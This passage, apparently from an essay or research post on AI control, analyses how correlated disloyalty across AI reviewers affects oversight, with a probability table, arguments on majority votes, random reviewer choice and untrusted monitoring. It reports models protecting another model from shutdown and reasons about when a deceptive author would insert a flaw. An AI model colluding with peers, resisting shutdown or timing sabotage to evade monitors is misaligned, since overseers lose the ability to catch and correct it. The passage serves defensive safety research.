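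Suppose each of three models has a 10% chance of being disloyal. In the middle row of the table, a shared cause determines the loyalty of all three half the time, and their loyalties are independent the rest of the time.

| Correlation of disloyalty | At least one disloyal | At least two disloyal | All three disloyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.1% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 18.6% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| 1 (for example, three copies) | 10% | 10% | 10% |

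Mixing leaves the average number of disloyal models at 0.3 in every row. It lowers the chance that all three are disloyal, but it also lowers the chance that all three are honest, from 90% with three copies of one model to 73% with three independent models.

Using different models reduces risk in some jobs and increases it in others. If the models search a program for a back door, one honest and capable reviewer may be enough, because the overseer can confirm what it finds. Three independent models then cut the risk from 10% to 0.1%. If the overseer takes a majority vote instead, the risk falls to 2.8%. But if each model has access to a secret that any of them could leak, using different models raises the risk from 10% to 27%. The overseer should therefore use different models to check the same work, and avoid giving all of them powers that one could abuse alone.

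Nobody has directly measured how strongly disloyalty is correlated across models. Models from different developers learn from similar data and go through similar training, and all eight models in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* sometimes protected another model from shutdown. These are reasons to doubt that the correlation is close to 0, but they do not show that these models would sabotage the same work.

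An honest reviewer also has to be good enough to find the error. Debate assumes that the two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful, and Chen and colleagues consider both assumptions potentially unrealistic. A mixed panel may miss the deliberate errors it is meant to catch if its honest models are the weakest.

The overseer can use different models as possible reviewers and pick one at random after the author has finished. If only one of five possible reviewers is honest and sure to spot a deliberate flaw, the flaw gets through at most 80% of the time. An author that needs a 90% chance of success would do better to leave the flaw out.

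In untrusted monitoring, a model that might be deceptive reviews another model's work. The reviewer is often a copy of the model it reviews, so the overseer cannot assume that the two would fail independently. Protection has to come instead from test cases that the reviewer cannot tell from real ones, along with trusted checkers and human audits.
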